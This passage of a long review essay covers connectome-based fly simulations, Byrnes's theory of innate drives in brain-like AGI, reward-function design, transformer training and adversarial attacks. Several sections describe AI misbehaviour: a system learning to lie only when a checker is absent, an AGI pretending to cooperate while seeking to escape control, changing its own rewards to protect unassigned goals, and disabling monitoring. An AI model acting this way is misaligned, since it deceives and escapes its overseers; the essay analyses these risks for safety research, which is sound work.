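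The simulation also got smell wrong, though less obviously. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, which help store memories of smells. In the simulation it activated 68 percent, and the most active cells were nearly the same for two different odours. Once started, the activity continued without any odour. The main cause was one class of neurons whose synapses were too strong when taken at face value, and cutting their output to 15 percent of its original level brought the response into the normal range. The software had also predicted the wrong transmitter for a neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells in real flies, so the simulated neuron excited them instead. Even with full access to the uncorrected model, a researcher would have been studying a pattern of activity that doesn't occur in real flies.

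These difficulties arise even in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring biologists published in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models with simulated bodies now reproduce specific worm behaviours. However, a reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, the paper on the worm-driven fly by Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues, called this line of work "largely unsatisfying". The worm connectome in that paper doesn't distinguish excitatory from inhibitory connections. Recordings also show that signals spread through the worm differently from predictions based on its anatomy, which Shiu and colleagues attribute to chemicals that act outside synapses. The fly model may look more successful partly because its best tests involve short reflexes whose inputs and outputs biologists already knew.

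### Training the unknown parameters

Researchers can train the missing numbers instead of guessing them. Machine Learning for Science (2024) describes a model of the fly's visual system that takes its connections from the connectome and learns its other parameters by training on a task, detecting motion in natural videos. The model covers 64 cell types and has 734 free parameters. Its developers then compared its neurons with recordings from living flies. The training did not guarantee a match, but The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the model accurately predicted which neurons respond to which visual stimuli. The match is therefore good evidence that the wiring and the task together capture something real about how the fly's visual system works.

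A trained model reveals less about the wiring when the trained part can do the job by itself. In the worm-driven fly, only the artificial networks between the worm's neurons and the fly's body were trained. Reviewers pointed out that nobody had replaced the worm's wiring with random connections to test whether it contributed anything. One also asked how the researchers could have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain instead of the worm's neurons.

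In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) partly test whether wiring matters by comparing untrained models with real and shuffled wiring. They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies with fixed weights and compared each with 30 rewired networks. Many of the rewired networks also produced a rhythm, and 9 of the 30 for one fly and 14 for the other were at least as rhythmic as the original. So a leg that swings back and forth is little evidence that a model's wiring matters.

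Walking also requires opposing muscles to take turns. Guan and colleagues measured this as the negative of the correlation between the two groups of motor neurons, averaged over 20 pairs, so that perfect alternation in every pair would score 1. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired ones reached 0.14 and 0.08. The real networks did better because neurons that excite one muscle's motor neurons tend to inhibit the opposing muscle's through an intermediate neuron, an arrangement the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups, the alternation disappeared but the rhythm continued. This is close to a faithful explanation, because it identifies a mechanism and predicts which change will break it.

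Minnick and colleagues used a similar control for a more complex behaviour. They put their untrained network in a simulated body. One fixed rule turned odours and looming objects into neural input, and another turned motor activity into steps and turns. The simulated body reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources across nine arenas with obstacles. It reached 18 percent with a rewired network, and 2 percent when the same leg commands were replayed with its senses off.

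How much such a comparison proves depends on what the rewiring preserves. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, found that two standard ways of shuffling a connectome sent more than 10 percent of the output from smell straight to motor groups, compared with 0.012 percent in the original. Adding this shortcut to the real connectome raised its fitness in simulated evolution. A shuffled network can therefore do better or worse than the original because of one large difference in layout, even if the fine details don't matter. Minnick and colleagues' rewiring kept each neuron's number of connections, as one of Park's shuffles did, so some of the gap between 95 and 18 percent might also come from a large difference in layout.

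### The virtual flies of 2026

Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced on 8 March that Eon Systems had connected a fly's brain to a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". The announcement gave no source for the number. Shiu and colleagues had reported the same figure for their model, which had no body, and Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.

Two days later, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which contains no accuracy figure for the embodied fly. It describes a fly assembled from published parts. Shiu's brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A few of the more than 1,000 neurons descending from the brain control turning, speed and grooming, with strengths the team chose by hand. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the leg movements. Input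 from the eyes reaches the brain model, but the account calls it "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Eon's published measurements therefore support the brain model's predictions about feeding and grooming, but not the behaviour of the fly in the video.

The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told *The Transmitter* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Shiu partly agreed, and said it was fair not to call the result a full copy of a fly.

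On 3 September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a better map, covering the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains 125 million connections, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. Because the map includes the nerve cord, a simulation can follow a signal from the eyes to the motor neurons of the legs, whereas Eon had to guess.

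Within days, hobbyists connected the network to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version of *Doom* in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, the network's activity operates the controls, and damage to the player activates two dopamine neurons as a training signal. In a video of *Super Mario 64*, Mario jumps around and keeps bumping into walls. Downes (2026) reports in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* that a simulated fly played *Pong* but never learned the game.

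Mineault objects that the fly's wiring contributes little to the more impressive demonstrations. One played the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, but its creator said that it had overtrained on a single song and made little use of what it saw. Other people trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the network by backpropagation until it played well. In systems like these, examining every neuron in the connectome might not explain why the fly made a move, because the cause could lie in another part of the system.

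### The compass ring

A ring of neurons deep in the fly's brain works as a compass. Active neurons excite their neighbours, and inhibitory cells called Δ7 neurons help suppress activity elsewhere on the ring, so only one patch stays active. The position of that patch represents the fly's heading. When the fly turns, another set of neurons passes the activity to the next position round the ring, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the direction of the turn. On a simplified ring with eight positions, each would cover 45 degrees, and a quarter turn would move the patch by two positions.

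Connectome researchers hope for this kind of explanation. The connections form a circle because headings are circular, and someone who knows the wiring can predict what happens when the fly turns or when an experimenter silences a cell type. Minnick and colleagues cite an earlier spiking model that reproduced the compass over a wide range of parameters, so the details missing from the wiring diagram may not matter much here.

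Even here, matching the behaviour doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) includes a pilot in which researchers trained how strongly neurons respond in networks with the male fly's compass wiring and in shuffled versions. Networks with 70 percent of their connections moved could hold a heading over 40 time steps as well as those with the real wiring. But none of the 12 shuffled networks formed a ring, whereas all four usable networks with real wiring did. Silencing the Δ7 neurons in those four raised the error over 200 steps from 4–18 degrees to 33–83 degrees.

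The trained networks were also fragile. Changing every weight by 1 percent in the most damaging combination raised the median error from 3 to 21 degrees. Random errors in a wiring diagram would usually do less harm, but synapse counts are only a rough guide to connection strength, and their errors are surely larger than 1 percent.

The same approach may not work on the mammalian cortex. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines their function, whereas much of the cortex's function comes from learning. Every fly has the ring, so researchers could work out the compass by combining experiments on many flies. A cortical neuron that helps someone recognise a friend's face has no exact counterpart in another person's brain. Its connections also needn't resemble what they store, since faces and words have no layout as simple as a circle.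 A complete map would include the learned connections, but researchers would have to work out their meaning separately for each brain, as they now do for each transformer.

Learning doesn't always make a circuit unreadable, though. Januszewski and Jain describe a map of a region of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain that learns to predict sensory signals. Combined with other data, the map produced what they call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. But that region has a regular, cerebellum-like structure, and researchers already had a good idea of what it does, neither of which is true of much of the cortex.

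### The microprocessor test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how useful complete data would be. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording had its full wiring diagram and could record every transistor without noise. They used the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

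They removed each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might silence a neuron. Slightly under half of the removals had no effect, slightly under half stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only one or two. Each transistor performs a small step that many programs can use, and a game depends on it only because of the instructions that game happens to run, so it would be misleading to call any of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Some transistors also seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none has that job. Another method identified the chip's clock and the signals for reading and writing memory. But none of the analyses recovered an engineer's explanation of the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers through an arithmetic unit.

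Brains differ from microprocessors in several ways. They work in parallel, their neurons have far more inputs than transistors do, and evolution doesn't design in neat modules as engineers do. Jonas and Kording accepted these differences and warned against generalising too far, but they still thought that methods meant to explain complex systems ought to do better on a simple one that engineers fully understand.

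A stronger reply is that choosing games as the behaviours to look for among the 6502's transistors was bound to mislead. The chip can run any program, and what makes *Donkey Kong* different from *Pitfall* is in the game cartridge. A fly's feeding reflex, by contrast, is largely in its wiring, and silencing single neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model did identify several that the living fly needs for this reflex. The human cortex falls somewhere in between. A good enough map would contain what a person has learned, because that is stored in the brain's connections, but the same general machinery can carry out very different tasks.

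Neuroscientists can also choose better experiments than removing one part at a time, but complete access doesn't make an exhaustive search practical. Shiu's model contains about 8.1 billion pairs of neurons, and simulating one second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread. Silencing every pair once would therefore take about 77,000 years on one thread, or about 13 years on the Loihi 2 chips that ran a similar fly model. The results would cover only one stimulus and would still need interpreting.

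The fly researchers avoided this search because earlier work had already shown which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. When the model made a surprising prediction, they could also check it in living flies. Researchers studying a human emulation would have much less of this help. Mapping a brain in enough detail currently destroys it, so they could compare the emulation only with recordings and observations made while the person was alive.

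## Where a brain-like system's goals would come from

A brain-like AGI would have to develop its goals as it learned about the world, because it would not be a copy of anyone. Steven Byrnes has published a detailed account of how that could happen, based on a theory of how people come to want things.

### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems*, part of an online series, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem, whose regions learn from scratch, and a steering subsystem, whose regions do not. A region learns from scratch if it produces nothing useful at first and improves only through learning during the animal's life. He estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains what the genome specifies in advance,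 such as how to vomit, when to get goosebumps, and that pain is bad.

The steering subsystem also sends the training signals. Human and squirrel cortexes probably run similar learning algorithms. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, the two animals still learn different skills because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards high social status.

The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing to send the right signals. A mouse flees when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a bird. The genome can't attach this reflex to the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which cortical neurons will represent birds. The superior colliculus, a separate visual area in the brainstem, detects the shape instead.

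Many human motives depend on ideas that no innate detector could recognise. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the researcher Adam Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, solve this problem. Each one learns to predict one steering signal from whatever the learning subsystem is currently representing, so the steering subsystem receives the prediction without needing the concepts behind it. For example, tickling makes a baby laugh because it combines mild signs of danger with overall safety. An assessor that predicts laughter gradually learns to respond to more abstract situations with the same combination, until a joke can trigger the innate laughter circuit.

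Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One of them learns roughly what engineers call a value function, an estimate of how good or bad a thought is overall.

### One learner, two goals

The usual way to learn a value function is temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton developed it as a graduate student in the 1980s by turning mathematical models of Pavlovian conditioning into an algorithm, according to The Transmitter's *What is intelligence*. A reward often comes at the end of a long chain of actions, and a learner that connects it only with the last action won't find out which earlier ones helped. Sutton's learner keeps a value V(s) for each situation s, which estimates the reward still to come. After each step it calculates an error:

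δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means the step turned out better than expected. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with a room on each side. In the left room it can hand a person their glasses, and in the right room it can pick up a coin. Either action ends the trip. All values start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot updates each value by adding half of the error. Its programmer sets a reward of 1 for the coin and 0 for the glasses.

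On the robot's first trip to the right, entering the room produces no error. Picking up the coin gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the room's value rises to 0.5. On the second trip, entering the room gives δ = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises the hall's value to about 0.23. The coin then gives δ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the room's value rises to 0.75. Trips to the left leave the left room's value at 0. If the robot heads for the room with the higher value, it now goes right, toward the coin.

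If the programmer moves the reward from the coin to the glasses without changing the learning code or the house, the same calculation raises the value of the left room, and the robot learns to help the person. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a larger example, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. AlphaZero gets better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but it would become superhuman at losing if the signs were reversed.

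The activity of some dopamine neurons resembles the reward prediction error δ, which is one reason to think that brains learn in a similar way. But people also use a model of the world to judge plans they have never tried. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls the algorithm of a brain-like AGI a variation on reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet.

### Three kinds of innate drive

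Byrnes calls the parts of the reward function innate drives, and *Two subsystems* sorts them into three kinds. The first kind is drives that a system probably needs in order to become intelligent. Curiosity is the most likely example, because a learner that begins with no knowledge needs a reason to explore. Curiosity alone might lead it to study the shapes of clouds forever, so it may also need a drive to attend to human speech and activity, which newborn babies seem to have. Both drives might matter only early in training, because an AGI that already wanted to design a better solar cell would look for information that helped it do so.

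The second kind covers the other human drives, including compassion, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness, as well as hunger, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders.

The third kind is any other drive a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to do whatever a supervisor wants. Nobody knows how to write the supervisor drive, and Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write any drive that would definitely keep an AGI under control.

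Drives and goals are different. For example, a person acquires the goal of getting out of debt by learning what debt is and how it affects things that innate drives make attractive or unpleasant.

### Why kindness might be missing

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to lack human social drives unless its developers make a special effort to include them. Developers want capable systems, and the quickest way to build them is to copy the brain's learning algorithms and add the few drives that intelligence requires. They don't know how the brain produces compassion, and they can finish the system without finding out. For the rest of the reward function, they will probably choose something easy to measure, such as a bank balance. This should work well until the system can raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank.

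The argument depends on social drives being unnecessary for intelligence. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can do science, carry out elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. Autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala, also have general intelligence, and their social motives differ widely. These cases show that social drives can vary widely without destroying intelligence, but they don't show that a mind with no social drives would develop normally. Sociopaths still have some social drives, as Byrnes says, and they grow up among people who have the ones they lack. However, an AGI could learn from people because it found them interesting, without caring what happened to them.

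His prediction about developers is less certain. Customers wouldn't want a callous product, so companies have a reason to work on kindness early. But if a simple reward makes weak systems behave well, companies may not discover the problem until the systems are much stronger.

*Two paths forward* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that raising an AGI in a loving family, a common suggestion, can't replace the drives that partly explain why children respond to affection. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, sometimes with terrible injuries as the result. Upbringing still matters, as cases of severely neglected children in Romanian orphanages show. According to a passage added in January 2026, a brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its release. Like an adult who has moved to a distant city, it would gradually adopt whatever habits suited its drives and surroundings. Its designers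 would control only its early experience, though that could still have lasting effects if the AGI took irreversible actions or altered itself to preserve its first desires.

Jeff Hawkins, who also studies the brain in order to build AI, divides it in nearly the same way but is much less worried. In *A Thousand Brains*, he writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". Byrnes summarises the argument as saying that the cortex is like a map on a table. Dangerous drives such as greed come from older parts of the brain, which Hawkins is not trying to copy. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone, because it wouldn't do anything. A working AGI needs some steering subsystem, and the AGI's safety depends on what that subsystem contains. Hawkins's argument is a good reason to think a pure predictor would be fairly safe. Byrnes agrees, but he doubts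 that a pure predictor would be an AGI.

### Evidence from cell types

If Byrnes is right about the brain, evolution could enlarge the learning subsystem by repeating a few components, while each new instinct might need components of its own. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, find this pattern in recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify cells by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but they largely repeat the same cell types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far more cell types, many confined to small areas.

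Chen and Macosko describe both patterns with a power law:

T = cN^b

Here T is the number of cell types, N is the number of neurons, and c and b are constants. The exponent b is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. In a made-up example, doubling the number of neurons would increase the number of cell types by about 23 percent if b were 0.3, and by about 130 percent if b were 1.2.

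The atlases are strong evidence that the two sets of regions differ, but weaker evidence for Byrnes's explanation. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, body temperature and swallowing, which alone involves dozens of muscles. They might need many cell types for these jobs even if they played no part in training the cortex. Chen and Macosko are not an independent check on Byrnes's explanation, since they credit him with the idea of the subsystems and thank him for help during the writing.

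Experiments that stimulate particular cells give more direct evidence about drives. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulation made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous, or produced a state like social isolation. In people, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair and shame. So these regions can produce social feelings as well as bodily ones, but the experiments don't show how such feelings develop into moral goals.

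Marblestone adds evidence that brains calculate complicated rewards internally. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memory than expected, but these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a learning centre. Both findings fit the idea of many separate teaching signals, though Marblestone says the details of the theory are still far from validated.

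### Objections to the two-part brain

Many researchers don't accept that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think evolution equipped it with specialised modules. Others compare evolution to pretraining and think the cortex inherits useful knowledge, which experience then refines. A foal can walk within an hour of birth, which looks like inherited knowledge, though Byrnes attributes such early abilities to the brainstem.

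If the cortex inherits important content, developers might have to copy that content to get general intelligence, and some social motives might come with it. A brain-like AGI would then be less alien than Byrnes expects, but not necessarily kinder, because rivalry and aggression could be inherited in the same way.

Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav's claims that the brain most likely has a single objective function, that it may not represent goals explicitly, and that reinforcement learning "is probably over". The first claim need not conflict with Byrnes's view that the brain combines its drives into one overall judgement of each thought. The second would matter more for safety, because if a brain-like system had no explicit goals, an inspector would have no single place to look for them.

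Byrnes accepts that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, but thinks much of the disagreement is about what the term means. Few would claim that the brain runs an algorithm from a current textbook. His argument relies only on the older, broader meaning, that animals tend to repeat what has brought them reward.

The line between the subsystems is also less sharp than the labels "learned" and "innate" imply. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance all change the strength of innate drives. They compare this to updating a variable in a program rather than to training a network. Even so, copying human drives would require copying the rules that govern how those drives change.

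### Why reward functions are hard to write

AI researchers have put much more work into maximising rewards than into choosing them. Byrnes guesses that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning would contain only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* reports that experts typically arrive at detailed reward functions through ad hoc trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of the functions, even though they were short and open to inspection.

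A program can reward or punish only what it detects, so a penalty meant to punish lying actually punishes getting caught. Suppose an AI system gets 1 point for finishing a task and loses 5 if a checker catches it lying, and that it can finish only by lying. If the checker catches every lie, lying earns 1 − 5 = −4. If the checker catches one lie in ten, lying earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, so the system learns to lie. If it can tell when the checker is absent, it can learn to lie only then.

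Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour or the state of the world. He argues that a capable AGI trained on one would eventually pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. Human social drives also respond to thoughts. People can feel proud or ashamed just by imagining a friend's reaction, even if the friend will never find out. An AGI with a similar drive might have a reason to behave well when nobody was watching. But its reward function would need something like a Thought Assessor to detect what the system was thinking about, and that detector could make mistakes.

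A second difficulty is that the system might not end up wanting what the reward function rewards. It judges plans by its learned values, and the reward arrives only after it has acted. Many people avoid addictive drugs that their innate reward system would rate highly, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but if an AI did something similar, its programmers would see a machine changing its rewards to protect goals that nobody gave it.

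Fixing one of these problems can worsen the other. Further training brings the learned values closer to the reward function, including its loopholes. If programmers stop training early, the system may keep mistaken values from its early experience. Byrnes adds in a comment that if programmers could write the right motivation perfectly as code, they might as well build it into the planner and remove the reinforcement learning.

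### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

*Two paths forward* describes two ways to get an AGI with acceptable goals. For a controlled AGI, the designers choose its goal, such as following its supervisor's instructions or designing a solar cell without causing harm. They use rewards, interpretability tools and other methods to produce that goal. For a social-instinct AGI, the designers reproduce the drives behind human morality and let the goals develop from experience. They would rely on knowing how the goals formed, and might not know what each goal was.

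Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts because humans show that such drives can lead to kindness, whereas there is no comparable example in nature of a controlled AGI. But the human example would be a reliable guide only if the AGI resembled people in every relevant way, and it wouldn't. It probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, it might simulate ten times as many neurons as a person has, and neuroscientists would probably have identified only part of the circuitry for its social drives. Nobody has a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral goals, which the AGI's designers would need.

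Designers would also want to leave out some human drives. In the January 2026 revision, Byrnes says he now thinks the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separable, so designers could strengthen the first and weaken the second. He expects this to have side effects, and other drives may be impossible to separate. For example, in his account, the same drive for approval makes people take pride in following good norms and enjoy mocking a stranger's unfashionable jeans.

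The right upbringing could also be slow. If an AGI ran 1,000 times faster than a brain, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. But 5,000 hours of live conversation with people would add about 30 weeks, even if the conversation were nonstop, so a developer who skipped it would have a large advantage. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might learn mostly from videos, which can be sped up, with labels showing which people deserve admiration.

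He recommends work on both approaches, since designers could combine them. For instance, social drives might restrain a controlled AGI in a situation its designers hadn't foreseen. Competition could undermine either approach, because human checks slow a system down and a ruthless AGI might outcompete a generous one.

Marblestone is more hopeful. He thinks the brain already has a working method of alignment, because a fairly simple steering subsystem keeps a far more sophisticated learner in line with its requirements. He proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species whose social instincts differ. This could give researchers a way to pursue Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI might need something like a maternal instinct. Byrnes likewise wants more connectome data to test his hypotheses about social drives.

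Human history gives mixed support for this hope. Chen and Macosko point out that refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media satisfy innate drives without serving the needs behind them. A more capable learner in a stranger environment would have more ways to do the same. Marblestone himself warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence. He also warns that the research would need large, years-long brain-mapping projects.

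### How transformers acquire their conduct

A transformer first learns how to behave by imitating its training text. In this stage, called pretraining, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from about 2.3 to 0.7. The training text contains patient explanations, kind advice, lies and threats, and the model learns to continue all of them, so it can produce kind sentences without a drive for kindness.

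Byrnes thinks this is the main reason that language models usually interpret instructions sensibly. He also considers it very different from human imitation, in which people choose whom to copy and a drive for approval makes them want to resemble those they admire. Pretraining instead changes a transformer's weights to match the text, whether or not anything in the model favours the result.

Developers then use reinforcement learning. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. It usually predicts their choices with

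P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that people will choose answer A about 73 percent of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Chen and Macosko see a weakness in adding this step after the model has acquired most of its abilities. They suggest that alignment may be difficult partly because AI systems lack the many opposing drives that evolution gave to brains. More drives wouldn't necessarily help, though, since people have all of them and still get addicted.

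Some developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow. Another language model can judge answers by those principles, and its judgements become rewards. Anthropic trains its Claude models with such a document. *Claude's new constitution*, the version published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

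A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that this is reward design too and deserves the same study. The commenter also thought Byrnes overestimated the role of imitation, because pretraining makes many kinds of behaviour possible and reinforcement learning mostly determines which ones are selected. If so, a language model's good conduct depends more on its rewards than Byrnes supposes.

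Transformers still have one clear advantage. By the time a developer starts rewarding honesty, the model has already learned from human text roughly what the word means. A brain-like AGI would begin without that concept, so its first rewards would have to rely on simpler signals. Developers could use a language model to judge its behaviour, but the language model could also miss some lies. The advantage may shrink as reinforcement learning takes up more of a transformer's training. Byrnes thinks his argument about hidden disobedience would apply equally to language models whose abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

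### Which goals are easier to inspect

In a simple brain-like AGI, the reward function could be the easiest part to read. It might be a few lines of code, like the rule that gives AlphaZero a point for winning. But those lines wouldn't show what goals the system had ended up with, because those would depend on its learned values and its world-model. Byrnes expects the world-model to be very hard to read.

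Byrnes gives several reasons why a brain-like AGI's world-model would be hard to interpret. Some knowledge may be impossible to explain, like the thousands of half-conscious habits of a charismatic salesperson. Even if researchers could explain one entry in the world-model, there would be millions more. The entries would also keep changing as the system learned, and a company that paused its AGI to study them might lose to one that didn't. Byrnes considers it irrelevant whether a language model would be even harder to interpret, since a plan for brain-like AGI would have to deal with these problems either way.

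Thought Assessors might make brain-like systems easier to interpret than transformers. Each assessor learns to predict a known signal, so researchers would know what its output represents, whereas with a sparse autoencoder they have to work out what each feature means. An inspector could present a plan to disable a monitoring system and read off whether the AGI rated it as good or bad. But the AGI might rate the plan as bad because it cared about its supervisors or because it expected to get caught, and researchers could only find out which by examining the world-model.

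Developers can search a transformer's training text, and anyone can read its constitution if one is published, but neither is enough to establish which goals, if any, its weights encode. Because the weights normally stay fixed after release, a discovery about them remains true until the developer updates the model. A brain-like AGI that keeps learning after release could acquire new goals as soon as the day after an inspection.

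The reward function would also become harder to read as it became more human. A drive to increase a bank balance takes one line of code, but it is the kind of drive that worries Byrnes most. Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem, with its countless special rules, to tax software. Copying human social drives could mean reproducing many of those rules. Some of them would respond to the system's own thoughts, so an inspector would have to understand part of the world-model to fully understand the reward function.

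## Whether brain-like systems behave predictably in new situations

A system with good goals could still behave unexpectedly after release. It might misread unfamiliar input. A disturbance as small as one extra spike might grow until it changed the system's behaviour. Or the system might have learned so much since its last safety test that the results no longer applied. A system can avoid one of these problems and still have another. For example, an image classifier with fixed weights can make the same mistake every time it receives the same slightly altered photograph, so its behaviour is repeatable even though it handles unfamiliar input badly.

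### Borrowing robustness from the brain

People usually cope with unfamiliar sights better than AI systems do, and Mineault and colleagues consider whether researchers could transfer this robustness to machines. In one of their examples, a change too small for people to notice makes an image classifier confidently label a chihuahua as a microwave. Inputs deliberately altered to cause such mistakes are called adversarial examples. Language models and superhuman Go programs have similar weaknesses. More training data helps, but no dataset covers every combination of events, such as a child running into the street in a snowstorm while a traffic light is broken.

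One explanation is that a network trained only for accuracy learns to use any pattern that predicts the right label. Some patterns, such as a dog's overall shape, still predict the label after small changes to the picture, but others, such as faint textures, may not. Fragile patterns probably far outnumber sturdy ones, so the network will rely on many of them. Evolution selected visual systems that kept working as conditions changed, so a network trained to represent pictures as a brain does might rely on sturdier patterns.

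Several experiments that Mineault and colleagues review support this idea. In one, researchers trained an image classifier partly to match the responses of about 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Its accuracy on noisy pictures was 22.5 percentage points higher than that of a classifier trained without brain data. In another, training with data from 188 macaque neurons raised accuracy under a deliberate attack by 20.9 points. In a third, researchers gave a standard classifier a first stage modelled on macaque visual cortex, which raised its accuracy under a stronger attack by 37.1 points.

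However, the attack in the 188-neuron experiment was very weak. It could change each pixel by at most 0.001, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Most of these experiments also compared the brain-trained network with an undefended one. The best defence so far is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs.

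Mineault and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. They trained a second network to imitate its internal activity on unaltered inputs, then attacked the second network. With the smallest training set, accuracy under attack was 45 percent after ordinary training, 62 percent after imitation and 68 percent after adversarial training. Adding imitation to adversarial training gained at most one more percentage point, though getting that point from adversarial training alone might take about twice the computation. In a similar test on photographs, the benefit of imitation shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the activity, which matters because recordings from real brains are noisy.

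Even if using recordings from the visual cortex succeeded completely, it would mainly make perception more reliable. A system could still recognise everything in an unfamiliar scene and act badly because its learned values gave poor guidance there.

### Attacks on spiking networks

Spiking networks might resist attacks for a different reason, since a small change in input often leaves a neuron on the same side of its threshold. To test this, researchers usually attack the network with its own gradients. The simplest attack takes one step:

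x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ∇L shows how changing each pixel value affects the network's error. The attack moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. Many researchers set ε to 8/255, which is 8 brightness steps out of 255.

Such small changes work because they add up. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If a network's score were a weighted sum of these values, with weights of 0.01 on average, each change would shift the score by about 0.0003, and all of them together would shift it by about 0.96. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

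Firing thresholds alone offer little protection against adversarial attacks. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a one-step attack reduced an undefended spiking network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 5.92 percent. The attack in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Lun et al., 2025) reached a 100 percent success rate on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

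Comparing spiking networks with ordinary ones is harder, because a gradient-based attack on a spiking network has to use surrogate gradients. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, tried several surrogates on each image and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. They also used an attack that needs no gradients. It repeatedly changes the image and measures the effect on the network's output, so it works the same way on both kinds of network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, for a spiking network and the ordinary network they converted it from. In both, 90 percent of the weights were zero.

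| Attack | Largest change per value | Spiking network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
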